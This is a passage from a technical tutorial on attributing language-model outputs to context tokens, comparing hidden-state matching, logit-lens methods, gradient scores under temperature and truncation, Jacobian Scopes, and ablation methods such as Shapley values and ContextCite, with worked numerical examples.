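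The results also vary with the setup. In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) reran the method on Llama 2 7B and got 77.1% on QuoteSum, compared with the 87.5% that Phukan and colleagues had reported. Part of the gap may arise because Ding and colleagues always used the middle layer and a window of eight tokens, whereas Phukan and colleagues picked the best layer for each model.

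### Comparing embeddings from a separate model

An embedding model turns a whole piece of text into one vector. To attribute an answer, the analyst encodes the answer span and each passage, then picks the passage whose vector is most similar to the answer span's. This method does not use the language model that wrote the answer.

Ding and colleagues matched individual tokens using hidden states from Qwen2 7B and found the right passage for 80.0% of spans on QuoteSum and 73.1% on Verifiability-granular. The same procedure with vectors from JinaBERT, a separate encoder, reached only 71.8% and 60.0%, even though JinaBERT uses the text on both sides of a token. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state for "one" in "one million dollars in 2012" contains nothing about the dollars or the year.

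A more elaborate version comes from Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*. For every token in the context, they encode the text that precedes it and store the resulting vector together with the token. To attribute an answer token, they encode the question and the answer up to that point and retrieve the K nearest stored vectors. Each neighbour then votes for its own token, with a weight of

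$$s(h, h') = \exp(-\gamma \|h - h'\|^2)$$

which shrinks as the distance between the two vectors grows. A set of stored entries is worth 1 if at least half the weighted vote goes to the actual answer token, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values divide this worth among the entries.

Computing Shapley values involves removing tokens only from the store, and the language model never runs on a shortened context. The scores therefore accurately describe the nearest-neighbour vote, but may or may not describe the language model. Methods that delete part of the context and regenerate the answer are ablation methods, even if they use embeddings to compare the new answer with the original.

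### Reading hidden states through the output matrix

A language model computes each logit with a dot product. Let $h^{(L)}$ be the hidden state after the last layer $L$, at the position whose next token the model is predicting. Many recent models first divide this vector by its root mean square, rms, and multiply each entry by a learned weight. If $u_v$ is the output matrix's vector for token $v$, and $\tilde{u}_v$ is the same vector with the learned weights multiplied in, then

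$$z_v = \frac{\tilde{u}_v \cdot h^{(L)}}{\text{rms}(h^{(L)})}$$

This is exact. Apart from the divisor, it is also linear in $h^{(L)}$.

If $\delta^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds to the running sum, then $h^{(L)} = h^{(l)} + \delta^{(l+1)} + \dots + \delta^{(L)}$ for any earlier layer $l$, and the logit splits accordingly:

$$z_v = \frac{\tilde{u}_v \cdot h^{(l)}}{\text{rms}(h^{(L)})} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \frac{\tilde{u}_v \cdot \delta^{(k)}}{\text{rms}(h^{(L)})}$$

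The logit lens applies the output matrix to $h^{(l)}$ as though it were the final state. It leaves out the later layers' contributions and divides by the root mean square of $h^{(l)}$ instead of that of $h^{(L)}$. Suppose $\tilde{u}_v \cdot h^{(l)}$ is 6, the later layers contribute −4, and the root mean square grows from 2 to 4. The lens gives a logit of 6/2 = 3, but the model's actual logit is (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5.

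With the divisor held fixed, the lens is a linear function of the earlier hidden state $h^{(l)}$, but it differs from the tangent in Taylor's theorem because it omits the later layers' terms $\delta^{(k)}$. Those terms also depend on $h^{(l)}$, so a tangent would include their response to a small change in it. A gradient's error shrinks faster than the change itself, but the lens's error may not, and the effect it predicts can have the wrong sign however small the change is.

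The lens has another problem when applied to context tokens. The model uses the hidden state at "Pal" in the Dave prompt to predict the token after "Pal", so projecting that state through the output matrix gives candidates for that position. A high value for some word doesn't mean that "Pal" makes the model produce that word at the end of the prompt.

Writing the final hidden state at the last position as a sum of one vector per input token avoids this problem. Ohio State University's *Clippers 2/7*, an announcement of a talk by Byung-Doh Oh, describes such a decomposition, which is exact if the model's activation function is piecewise linear. If the final divisor is held fixed, each vector contributes its own share of the logit. Like Golden's frozen matrices, these vectors come from a single run with every token present, so they don't show how the other vectors would change if one token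 were missing.

### Token Distribution Dynamics

In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built an attribution method, Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD), on the logit lens. They first checked that projections from all positions and layers are interpretable. After "Some", for example, intermediate layers of Llama 2 gave "Someone" and "Somewhere". On average, the projected distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final one across layers.

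TDD explains why a model prefers a target token $w_t$ to an alternative $w_a$, such as "waitresses" over "picture" after "Amanda was respected by some". The forward version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt once, and read the next-token probabilities at every position from the final layer.
2. At each position $i$, compute $r_i = p_i(w_t) - p_i(w_a)$.
3. Give token $i$ the score $r_i - r_{i-1}$, and the first token the score $r_1$.

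Because the method reads only the final layer, it skips no layers and makes none of the logit lens's approximations. The scores also add up exactly to the model's preference at the end of the prompt, because the intermediate terms cancel. The weakness is that those intermediate terms measure preferences about the very next word. The score for "respected" is the change in the model's preference between "waitresses" and "picture" as the next word, from just before "respected" to just after it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really". Neither "like" nor "hate" is likely straight after "novel", so comparing them there can be misleading.

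The backward version starts with the last token alone and adds earlier ones one at a time, rerunning the model each time. If $r_i$ now stands for the preference given only tokens $i$ to $n$, token $i$ scores $r_i - r_{i+1}$. Much like an ablation, this makes a finite change to the input, but it measures each token's effect only when all earlier tokens are missing. In the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and an absent token counted as 0, adding tokens from the end gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, while adding them from the start reverses the scores. TDD's bidirectional version sums the two scores, so each token in this example would score 1, for a total of 2, twice the true change.

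The backward version of TDD changes the input and observes the output, so Pramanik and colleagues, who chose that version for their own comparison, describe it poorly when they object that TDD conflates correlation with causation. They also object that the scores are highly sensitive to the choice of target and alternative, but changing that pair changes what is being explained. For example, Feng and colleagues expect "some" to explain the choice of "waitresses" over "waitress", and "respected" to explain the choice of "waitress" over "pictures".

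Feng and colleagues proposed TDD partly to avoid the linear approximations of gradient methods. In one of their tests, they blanked every token in a prompt, restored tokens in order of score, and averaged the target's probability relative to the alternative. On GPT-2, a contrastive version of gradient × input reached 64.71%, forward TDD 67.28% and backward TDD 70.46%. The test makes large changes to the input, which may favour a method that does the same. Forward TDD took 0.14 seconds per prompt on Llama 2 7B, the gradient method 0.6 and backward TDD 0.91.

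### Cosine similarity does not approximate the output

A linear approximation of a target $f$ predicts the value of $f$ after a change to the input. Gradient × input does this, and the logit lens does it badly. The cosine similarity between an answer token and a context token predicts nothing about $f$, because its formula contains no target, derivative or changed input.

The difference is clear in a linear model. Suppose each hidden state at the matching layer has three entries. The answer token's hidden state is (1, 0, 0), context token A's is (1, 1, 0), and context token B's is (1, 0, 1). A later attention head gives each context token a weight of 0.5, regardless of its vector, and adds four times the weighted average of their second entries to the target logit. The logit is 4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 2. Replacing a token means changing its vector to (1, 0, 0).

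| | Cosine with the answer | Logit after replacement | True effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.707 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Token B | 0.707 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient estimate is exact because the model is linear here. Cosine similarity gives both tokens the same score although only A affects the logit, so it is not a linear approximation, which would also be exact here. For a second candidate whose logit depends on the third entry in the same way, only B would affect that logit, but both cosines would still be 0.707.

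*Finding the Evidence* (2026) argues that cosine similarity between deep hidden states detects whether a token belongs to the same reasoning step as a decision. One argument is that two final hidden states pointing in the same direction give the same logits, which is true because the normalisation removes their lengths. Another is that reasoning content takes up far more of the hidden state than a token's structural role, so the word "therefore" has dissimilar vectors in two different derivations. Both arguments may be right, but they concern shared content, not the effect of deleting a token. If a document states the same fact twice, both statements share content with the answer, even if deleting either one would not change it.

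Similarity can be useful in practice even without this justification. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) applies the same cosine formula to training examples. The paper calls similarity less theoretically justified than gradients but notes that earlier work had found it could outperform them.

Ding and colleagues tested hidden-state matching by having Qwen2 7B answer the QuoteSum questions, deleting the passage that the method selected, and measuring how much the log-probability of the answer span fell. The average fall was 5.85, compared with 5.70 for a gradient method, 0.81 for a random passage, and 6.41 for the passage whose deletion caused the largest fall, which they found by trying them all. Matching took 84.5 milliseconds per span, and the gradient method took 2,921.8 milliseconds, about 35 times as long.

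When Ding and colleagues matched hidden states from Llama 2 instead, the fall was 5.97, slightly larger than with Qwen2's own hidden states. Llama 2 did not write these answers, so its hidden states cannot record how Qwen2 produced them. More likely, the method finds the matching text, and deleting the text a model copied from usually makes the copy less probable.

### How small changes flip a match

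In hidden-state matching, the document comes before the answer, so sampling a different answer changes only the answer's vectors. These depend on the preceding text as well as the token, so "golf" after "travel," and "golf" after "playing" have different vectors at every layer where the prefix has had an effect. Phukan and colleagues found higher accuracy for spans later in an answer and suggest that the accumulated context is the reason.

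The cosine changes gradually with the vectors, but the result of applying a threshold to it can change abruptly. *LAQuer* (2025), which reuses the method of Phukan and colleagues, sets the threshold at 0.7 and takes hidden states from layer 5. Two vectors at an angle of 45 degrees have a cosine of 0.707, so the answer token counts as copied. At 46 degrees, the cosine is 0.695 and the token gets no attribution.

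The threshold has no natural value. Phukan and colleagues tuned it for each model and layer, and earlier layers needed higher values. Marking every token as copied is stable but uninformative, yet it scored best by their measure on Verifiability-granular.

When the attribution goes only to the most similar window, a tiny change in the answer's vector can also move all of it to a different passage, for example if one window scores 0.812 and another 0.809. If both passages contain the same sentence, the move doesn't matter to a reader checking the answer, but a stability measure that compares token positions counts it as a complete change.

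The jump is easy to calculate for TokenShapley with K = 1. Suppose the answer token is "golf" and the store has one entry for "golf" and one for "tennis".

| Nearest entry | Score of the "golf" entry | Score of the "tennis" entry |
|---|---|---|
| "golf" | 1 | 0 |
| "tennis" | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If "golf" is the nearest entry, the vote is correct whenever "golf" is present. If "tennis" is nearest, "golf" makes the vote correct only when "tennis" is absent. The two distances may differ only slightly in either case, so a small change in wording can cause a jump from one case to the other. An experiment that samples a new answer at each temperature will therefore measure both the changes in wording and the jumps they trigger.

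## What temperature and truncation do to a score

Temperature can change the gradient score of a fixed text only if the analyst takes the target from the processed distribution, which gives the target a different gradient. Many analysts instead use the plain softmax, which has no temperature. For example, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes the summed log-probabilities of an answer under the plain softmax.

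### The gradient at temperature τ

Let $z_v(X)$ be the logit of candidate $v$. At temperature τ, the log-probability of the target $y$ is

$$\log p_\tau(y) = \frac{z_y}{\tau} - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)$$

The first term has the gradient $\nabla z_y/\tau$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second term's logarithm is an average of all the candidates' gradients, each weighted by its probability and divided by τ. Together they give

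$$\nabla \log p_\tau(y) = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\nabla z_y - \sum_v p_\tau(v)\, \nabla z_v\Big)$$

Temperature enters the score through the factor 1/τ and the weights $p_\tau(v)$. The factor multiplies every context token's score by the same number, so it cannot change their order. The weights determine which alternatives the target is compared with, and changing them can reorder the context tokens.

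Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, with logits (2, 1, 0), and A is the target. The context has two tokens with one-number embeddings $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and the logits are exactly linear in them:

$$z = (0, 0, 2) + x_1\,(1, 0, 1) + x_2\,(1, 1, -3)$$

Token 1 raises the logits of A and C equally, so it raises A only relative to B. Its gradient score is $p_\tau(B)/\tau$. Token 2 raises the logits of A and B equally and lowers C's by 3, so it raises A only relative to C, by 4 logits. Its gradient score is $4p_\tau(C)/\tau$. Because both embeddings equal 1, gradient × input gives the same scores.

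With the model, text and target token fixed, changing the temperature reverses the ranking of the two tokens. At τ = 1, token 1 scores 0.245 and token 2 scores 0.360, so token 2 ranks first. At τ = 0.5, token 1 scores 0.235 and token 2 scores 0.127, so token 1 ranks first. The scores are equal when B is four times as likely as C. Since $p_\tau(B)/p_\tau(C) = e^{1/\tau}$, this happens at τ = 1/ln 4, or about 0.72.

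As τ approaches 0, the most likely rival gets nearly all the weight not on the target. If the target is the top candidate, that weight shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/τ grows, so all scores go to zero. Their ratio still depends on the most likely rival, which is B here, and token 2 doesn't change the target's lead over B. If the target is not the top candidate, the scores can grow without limit. With B as the target, token 1 scores −0.755 at τ = 1, −1.765 at τ = 0.5 and about −10 at τ = 0.1.

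At high temperatures the weights become equal, and the gradient approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\nabla z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \nabla z_v\Big)$$

for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The scores shrink as 1/τ, but after multiplication by τ they settle at 1/3 for token 1 and 4/3 for token 2. In a real vocabulary, this limit compares the target with the average of tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in the context.

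*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) derives the same two effects for training image classifiers. The factor 1/τ changes the size of each training step, and the softmax weights change its direction. A low temperature concentrates the correction on the most confusable wrong class, while a high one spreads it across all wrong classes.

### Removing the tokens instead

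Removing token 1 changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, −1), so A and B tie. Removing token 2 changes them to (1, 0, 3), so C goes from lowest to highest. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for token 1 and the second for token 2. The "removal" column gives the fall in $\log p_\tau(A)$.

| τ | Gradient | Gradient plus second-order term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.072, 0.005 | 0.213, 0.047 | 0.675, 7.982 |
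| 0.5 | 0.235, 0.127 | 0.442, 0.627 | 0.559, 3.878 |
| 1 | 0.245, 0.360 | 0.337, 1.016 | 0.351, 1.762 |
| 2 | 0.154, 0.373 | 0.180, 0.676 | 0.182, 0.784 |

Token 2 matters more than token 1 at every temperature, because removing it leaves A with a lower probability. Removing token 1 makes $1/p_\tau(A)$ equal to $2 + e^{-2/\tau}$, while removing token 2 makes it $1 + e^{-1/\tau} + e^{2/\tau}$, which is always larger.

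Lowering the temperature reduces the gradient score of token 2 but increases its removal score. At τ = 0.5, C has a probability of only 1.6%, so a small change to its logit hardly affects A and the gradient is small. But removing token 2 puts C two logits ahead, and a low temperature magnifies that lead.

Temperature can also change the order of removal scores. Suppose the same logits of (2, 1, 0) included a contribution of (0, 0, −1.9) from a third token. Removing it would lower $\log p(A)$ by 0.413 at τ = 1, more than the 0.351 for token 1. At τ = 0.5, the drop would be 0.527, less than token 1's 0.559. The ablation ranking reverses, this time because the order of the tokens' actual effects on the processed distribution has changed.

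### What the Hessian adds

The table's third column comes from differentiating the gradient once more. The weights depend on $X$ as well, with

$$\nabla p_\tau(v) = \frac{p_\tau(v)}{\tau}\Big(\nabla z_v - \sum_u p_\tau(u)\nabla z_u\Big)$$

Substituting this gives

$$\nabla^2 \log p_\tau(y) = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\nabla^2 z_y - \sum_v p_\tau(v)\nabla^2 z_v\Big) - \frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\text{Cov}(\nabla z)$$

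The covariance is taken over the candidates, which have probabilities $p_\tau$. The first term contains the curvature of the network's logits, which is zero in the example. The covariance term comes from the softmax, so a processed log-probability is curved even when the logits are linear.

For token 2 the variance is $16\,p_\tau(C)(1 - p_\tau(C))$. At τ = 0.5 this is 0.250, and dividing by τ² gives 1.000. Adding half of that to the gradient score of 0.127 gives 0.627. This second-order estimate puts the two tokens in the right order again, but it is still less than a sixth of the true fall of 3.878. At τ = 0.25 it gets the order wrong too. As with the general Taylor remainder, the curvature at the starting point does not describe a long step well.

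The covariance term also makes tokens that contribute separately to the logits interact in their effect on $\log p(A)$. At τ = 1, removing both tokens lowers $\log p(A)$ by 1.832, while the drops from removing each token alone add up to 2.113.

The same formula applies to HETA. Pramanik and colleagues define their curvature term on the raw distribution, so it doesn't depend on τ for a fixed text. If an analyst used processed log-probabilities instead, the softmax part would scale with 1/τ², which is steeper than the gradient's dependence on τ. In the example, ranking by the size of the second derivative puts token 2 first down to a temperature of about 0.35 and token 1 first below that. The order still flips, but at a different temperature than it does with the gradient.

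The covariance term is also the same for every target, because $y$ does not appear in it. With linear logits, a curvature score would therefore be the same for A, B and C. The Hessian can differ between targets only through the curvature of the network's logits.

### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

With A's logit as the target, both tokens score 1. Dividing the logit by τ makes both scores 1/τ, so they tie at every temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't reorder scores for a logit target because the target doesn't include the logits of B and C.

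That omission creates a different problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. For example, adding $5x_2$ to all three logits would raise token 2's logit score from 1 to 6 without changing the model's distribution for any input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding the same quantity, computed from one corner of a late layer, to every class's logit. The change strongly distorts heatmaps based on logits but doesn't affect the predictions or the heatmaps based on probabilities.

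Switching from log-probability to probability makes little difference for a single target, because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, so every context token's score is multiplied by the same $p$. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour targets after the softmax, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, where logits may work better.

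Log-odds remove some of the vanishing without ignoring the rivals. The log-odds of $y$ are $\log[p/(1-p)]$, and their gradient is the log-probability gradient divided by $1 - p$. At temperature τ this is

$$\nabla \log\frac{p_\tau(y)}{1 - p_\tau(y)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\nabla z_y - \sum_{v \neq y} \frac{p_\tau(v)}{1 - p_\tau(y)}\,\nabla z_v\Big)$$

The weights of the tokens other than A now add up to 1, however likely A is. In the example, the scores are 0.731 and 1.076 at τ = 1, and 1.762 and 0.954 at τ = 0.5. They no longer shrink as A becomes more likely, but their order still flips at about τ = 0.72, because dividing by $1 - p_\tau(A)$ scales both scores by the same factor.

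The division has a larger effect when a method adds up scores for targets of different confidence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace a model's answers to its training documents by comparing gradients with respect to the model's weights. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. When one method counted every document token, the share of responsible documents it recovered was 0.01 with log-probabilities and 0.35 with log-odds. With log-odds and only each document's top ten token scores, the share rose to 1.00. Context attribution for a multi-token answer adds up scores for the answer's tokens in a similar way, so a confident token can contribute almost nothing to the total there too.

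At τ = 1, the bracket in the log-odds formula is also the "weighted contrast" that Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) test in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They reproduced experiments with Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients at a late layer of an image classifier into a heatmap. In bird photographs with two plausible species, they blurred everything except the regions that the heatmap marked as favouring the runner-up. The runner-up's probability relative to the top species rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with heatmaps based on logits, and to 0.759 with those based on the softmax output.

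*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that gradient methods gave considerably different results for the two targets, and that explaining logits located the relevant part of the image better. The findings are compatible because a region can contain evidence for a class without favouring it over the closest competing class.

### Why signed scores average to zero

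Suppose an analyst draws $y$ from $p_\tau$, computes the gradient of $\log p_\tau(y)$ at the same temperature, and averages over many draws. The expected result is zero for every context token:

$$\sum_y p_\tau(y)\,\nabla \log p_\tau(y) = \sum_y \nabla p_\tau(y) = \nabla \sum_y p_\tau(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Raising one candidate's probability must lower the combined probability of the others by the same amount. The proof also works for whole continuations of a fixed maximum length, because their probabilities add up to 1 too. Gradient × input also averages to zero, because the embeddings don't change from draw to draw.

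At τ = 1, the example gives these scores:

| Sampled token | Probability | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.245 | −0.755 | 0.360 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.245 | −3.640 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 |

Token 2 scores +0.360 in 91% of draws and −3.640 in the rest. Both values are correct for their targets. A signed score from a single sample measures how much a token favours that sample over the model's average alternative. Its sign can therefore change with the next draw, and it does not show whether the token matters to the distribution as a whole.

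The identity needs the same distribution for sampling and scoring. If the analyst samples at one temperature and scores with the raw distribution, the average is generally not zero:

| Sampling temperature | Average raw score of token 1 | Average raw score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.062 | −0.385 |

Both averages change sign as the sampling temperature passes 1, although the raw score for each individual target stays fixed.

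Squaring the scores before averaging prevents the cancellation. At τ = 1, the averages are then 0.185 for token 1 and 1.311 for token 2, which are the variances from the Hessian. Ablation scores don't cancel either. The fall in log-probability, averaged over draws from the full context's distribution, is the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the token, which is 0.106 for token 1 and 1.402 for token 2.

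### Jumps from top-k and top-p

Let $S$ be the set of candidates that truncation keeps. As long as $S$ stays the same, the gradient formula still holds, with the probabilities renormalised within $S$. Candidates outside $S$ drop out of the comparison.

With k = 2 at τ = 1, top-k keeps A and B. Token 1's gradient score rises from 0.245 to 0.269. Token 2's score falls from 0.360 to zero because token 2 raises both remaining logits by the same amount, and, as Lerma and Lucas describe, moving all logits equally doesn't change the softmax output. But removing token 2 brings C back into the top two and pushes B out. The processed log-probability of A then falls by 1.814, compared with 0.380 for removing token 1. Token 2's gradient score doesn't reflect this drop because top-k had excluded C.

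Temperature does not affect which tokens top-k keeps, since dividing all logits by τ preserves their order. A change in the context can reorder the logits and so change which tokens are kept. As $x_2$ falls from 1, the logit of C overtakes that of B at $x_2 = 0.75$, and C replaces B. Both logits equal 0.75 at that point, so the replacement leaves $\log p(A)$ unchanged, but the gradient score of token 2 jumps from 0 to 1.076 because C is now the only token kept besides A.

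Integrated Gradients can handle this kind of jump. Moving only $x_2$ from a baseline of 0 to its value of 1 gives token 2 a score of 1.814, the same score that removing the token gives.

Top-p changes the number of candidates, which makes the probabilities themselves jump. If the program applies temperature first and then top-p at 0.9, the example has three ranges:

| Temperature | Candidates kept | Gradient score of token 1 | Gradient score of token 2 |
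|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.44 | A | 0 | 0 |
| about 0.44 to 1.07 | A, B | 0.269 at τ = 1 | 0 |
| above about 1.07 | A, B, C | 0.154 at τ = 2 | 0.373 at τ = 2 |

As the temperature passes 1.07, token 2's score jumps from 0 to 0.373, and $\log p(A)$ drops by 0.105. A small change in the context can cause the same jump at a fixed temperature. Integrated Gradients cannot account for this jump, because its integral leaves out any sudden drop and completeness requires the target to change continuously along the path.

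The target can also fall outside $S$. With k = 1, the program always chooses A in the original context, so A's processed log-probability is 0 and every gradient score is zero. Removing token 2 makes C the only candidate, so A's processed log-probability becomes minus infinity and the ablation score is infinite. To get a finite score, the analyst would have to use probabilities, cap the scores or leave truncation out of the target.

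### How a repetition penalty adds a direct route

Under temperature or truncation, a context token affects the processed target only through the logits. A repetition penalty adds a second route, because it adjusts the logits according to which tokens are in the context.

Suppose token 1 is an earlier occurrence of B and the penalty is 1.2. At τ = 1, the program lowers B's logit from 1 to 0.833. If the analyst deletes token 1, the model computes logits of (1, 1, −1) and the program no longer penalises B. The log-probability of A falls by 0.389. It would have fallen by 0.315 if the program had kept penalising B, so lifting the penalty accounts for 0.075 of the drop.

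A gradient score omits this part because whether B occurs in the context is a yes-or-no condition with no derivative. Automatic differentiation therefore treats the penalty as fixed and gives token 1 a score of 0.215. If B occurred twice, deleting either copy alone would leave the penalty in place, so each copy's direct effect would be zero. An ablation that replaces token 1 with another word can also penalize that word.

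The penalty multiplies or divides logits instead of subtracting a constant. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the raw distribution unchanged but, with B penalised, raises the processed probability of A from 0.691 to 0.837, because dividing 11 by 1.2 lowers B by much more than dividing 1 does. The arbitrary constant that Srinivas and Fleuret identified in logit gradients can therefore also affect penalised probabilities. The slope changes abruptly from 1.2 to 0.833 when a penalised logit rises above zero.

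### Jacobian Scopes

Instead of choosing between a logit and a log-probability, an analyst can choose a direction in the model's final hidden state. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues turn this into a family of gradient scores. Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation and $J_t = \partial h/\partial x_t$ its matrix of derivatives with respect to the embedding of token $t$. For a direction $v$, the score is

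$$\text{Influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|$$

This unsigned score is, to first order, the most that a unit-length change in a token's embedding can move $h$ along $v$. One backward pass computes it for every context token.

Semantic Scope uses the output matrix's vector for a chosen token as $v$, so the score is the length of that token's logit gradient. In one example with Llama 3.2 1B, the instruction word "deceive" has the most influence on the logit of "truthful".

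Fisher Scope has no target token. With $W$ for the output matrix, the Fisher information matrix

$$F = W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

measures how far a small movement of $h$ changes the next-token distribution. It is the covariance of the output vectors under $p$, the same kind of covariance as in the Hessian above. A small movement $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$. There is no first-order term because the gradients of $\log p$ average to zero. Fisher Scope takes the direction in which $F$ is largest as $v$. Liu and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as translation, where several next words may be acceptable.

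Temperature Scope uses the direction of $h$, so it explains the length $\|h\|$. A longer vector in the same direction multiplies all logits by the same factor, just as a lower temperature would. The measure suits forecasts of numerical series, where the model's probabilities often form a bell shape over neighbouring numbers. The variance of such a distribution is inversely proportional to $\|h\|$ when the direction is fixed. But a model can also become more confident when the direction of $h$ changes, which this score does not capture.

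To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the correct next token's log-probability. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, where a more negative number is better:

| Method | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | IWSLT2017 (German–English translation) |
|---|---|---|
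| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.67 | −0.58 |
| Gradient × input (length) | −1.12 | −0.77 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −0.78 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −0.76 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −0.80 |

The two scores computed without a target token do about as well as those that use one. Their differences from gradient × input are small, and the ranking varies by model. On translation with Gemma 3 4B, Temperature Scope reached only −0.99, compared with −1.17 for gradient × input and −1.20 for Integrated Gradients.

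Liu and colleagues also examined why Integrated Gradients often did worse. Near the all-zero baseline, gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning, and this part of the path dominated the integral. They conclude from the test that first-order sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. The results support this for groups of high-scoring tokens, averaged over many passages, but a method can pass such a test and still score individual tokens wrongly.

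The three-candidate example shows how far the variants can disagree. If the three logits are themselves the hidden state, so that $W$ is the identity matrix, the scores at τ = 1 are:

| Variant | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope, target A | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher Scope | 0.647 | 0.428 |
| Temperature Scope | 0.894 | 1.342 |

Fisher Scope ranks token 1 first, although the complete Fisher information is 0.185 for token 1 and 1.311 for token 2. It uses a single direction, which mostly contrasts A with B and so misses most of token 2's effect on C. That direction accounts for 76% of the matrix's total in the example. Liu and colleagues report that this share averages about 37% for Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, but adding up to 255 more directions improved their test results only marginally.

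They compute $F$ from the raw distribution. If they used the processed distribution at τ = 0.5 instead, the Fisher Scope scores in the example would be 0.684 and 0.178, so sampling temperature can change the ratio between them. Temperature cannot change the ratio between Semantic Scope scores or between Temperature Scope scores, because dividing the hidden state by τ divides all of those scores by τ.

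## How ablation methods differ and where they are linear too

Ablation scores measure finite changes directly, so they include effects that a gradient misses, such as a saturated attention head shifting to another position. Combinations of tokens are difficult to handle because a context of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets. Ablation methods differ in which subsets they test and how they turn the results into one number per token.

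### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removes tokens one at a time, keeping all the others in place, and records how much the target falls. This takes n + 1 runs for n tokens, including one on the full text. Each score is exact for the removal it describes, however nonlinear the model is.

The scores can still be misleading about the effect of removing several tokens. Suppose a document gives the answer to a question in two places, token 1 and token 2. Let the target be 1 if the model sees at least one of them, and so answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. Removing either token alone leaves the target at 1, so both tokens score zero, although removing both drops the target to 0.

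Shapley values test each token in the company of every possible subset of the others. With $v(S)$ for the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present, token $i$ scores

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

With these weights, token $i$'s score is how much the target rises when token $i$ is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time to an empty context. The example has two orders. In each, the first token raises the target from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each token scores 0.5.

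Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the mirror image of this case, in which the answer needs both tokens.

| | Either token suffices | Both tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target with two, one and no tokens | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases, but they add up to 0 in one and 2 in the other, while the true change is 1 in both. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the target's value on the full context and its value on the empty one. But they are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so an analyst who sees them cannot tell whether deleting one token would do nothing or ruin the answer.

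Exact Shapley values for the 18 tokens of the Dave prompt would take $2^{18}$ = 262,144 runs. Analysts therefore sample some token orders, or score a stand-in for the model that takes less compute, such as the nearest-neighbour vote of Xiao and colleagues. Naudot and colleagues also describe a sliding window, which computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring tokens and keeps all other tokens in place. A window of one token gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the ordinary Shapley values.

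Between these extremes, the scores need not add up to the target for the full set of tokens, and interchangeable tokens can score differently. In Naudot and colleagues' example, the target is 1 for exactly {a, b} or {b, c}, 2 for all four tokens {a, b, c, d}, and 0 otherwise. With a window of two, the algorithm gives a, b, c and d scores of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. These add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c score differently although they are interchangeable. The scores printed in the paper are lower because the calculation leaves out the tokens outside the window, but the paper's conclusion still holds.

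### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes parts of the context, usually sentences, at random instead of testing chosen subsets. It then fits a simple model to the results.

1. For each of the d parts, toss a fair coin and delete the part if it comes up tails. Record the result as a list $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
2. Rescore the original response after the shortened context and the question, and read its probability $p(v)$.
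3. Convert the probability to log-odds.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, for example 32 times in all.
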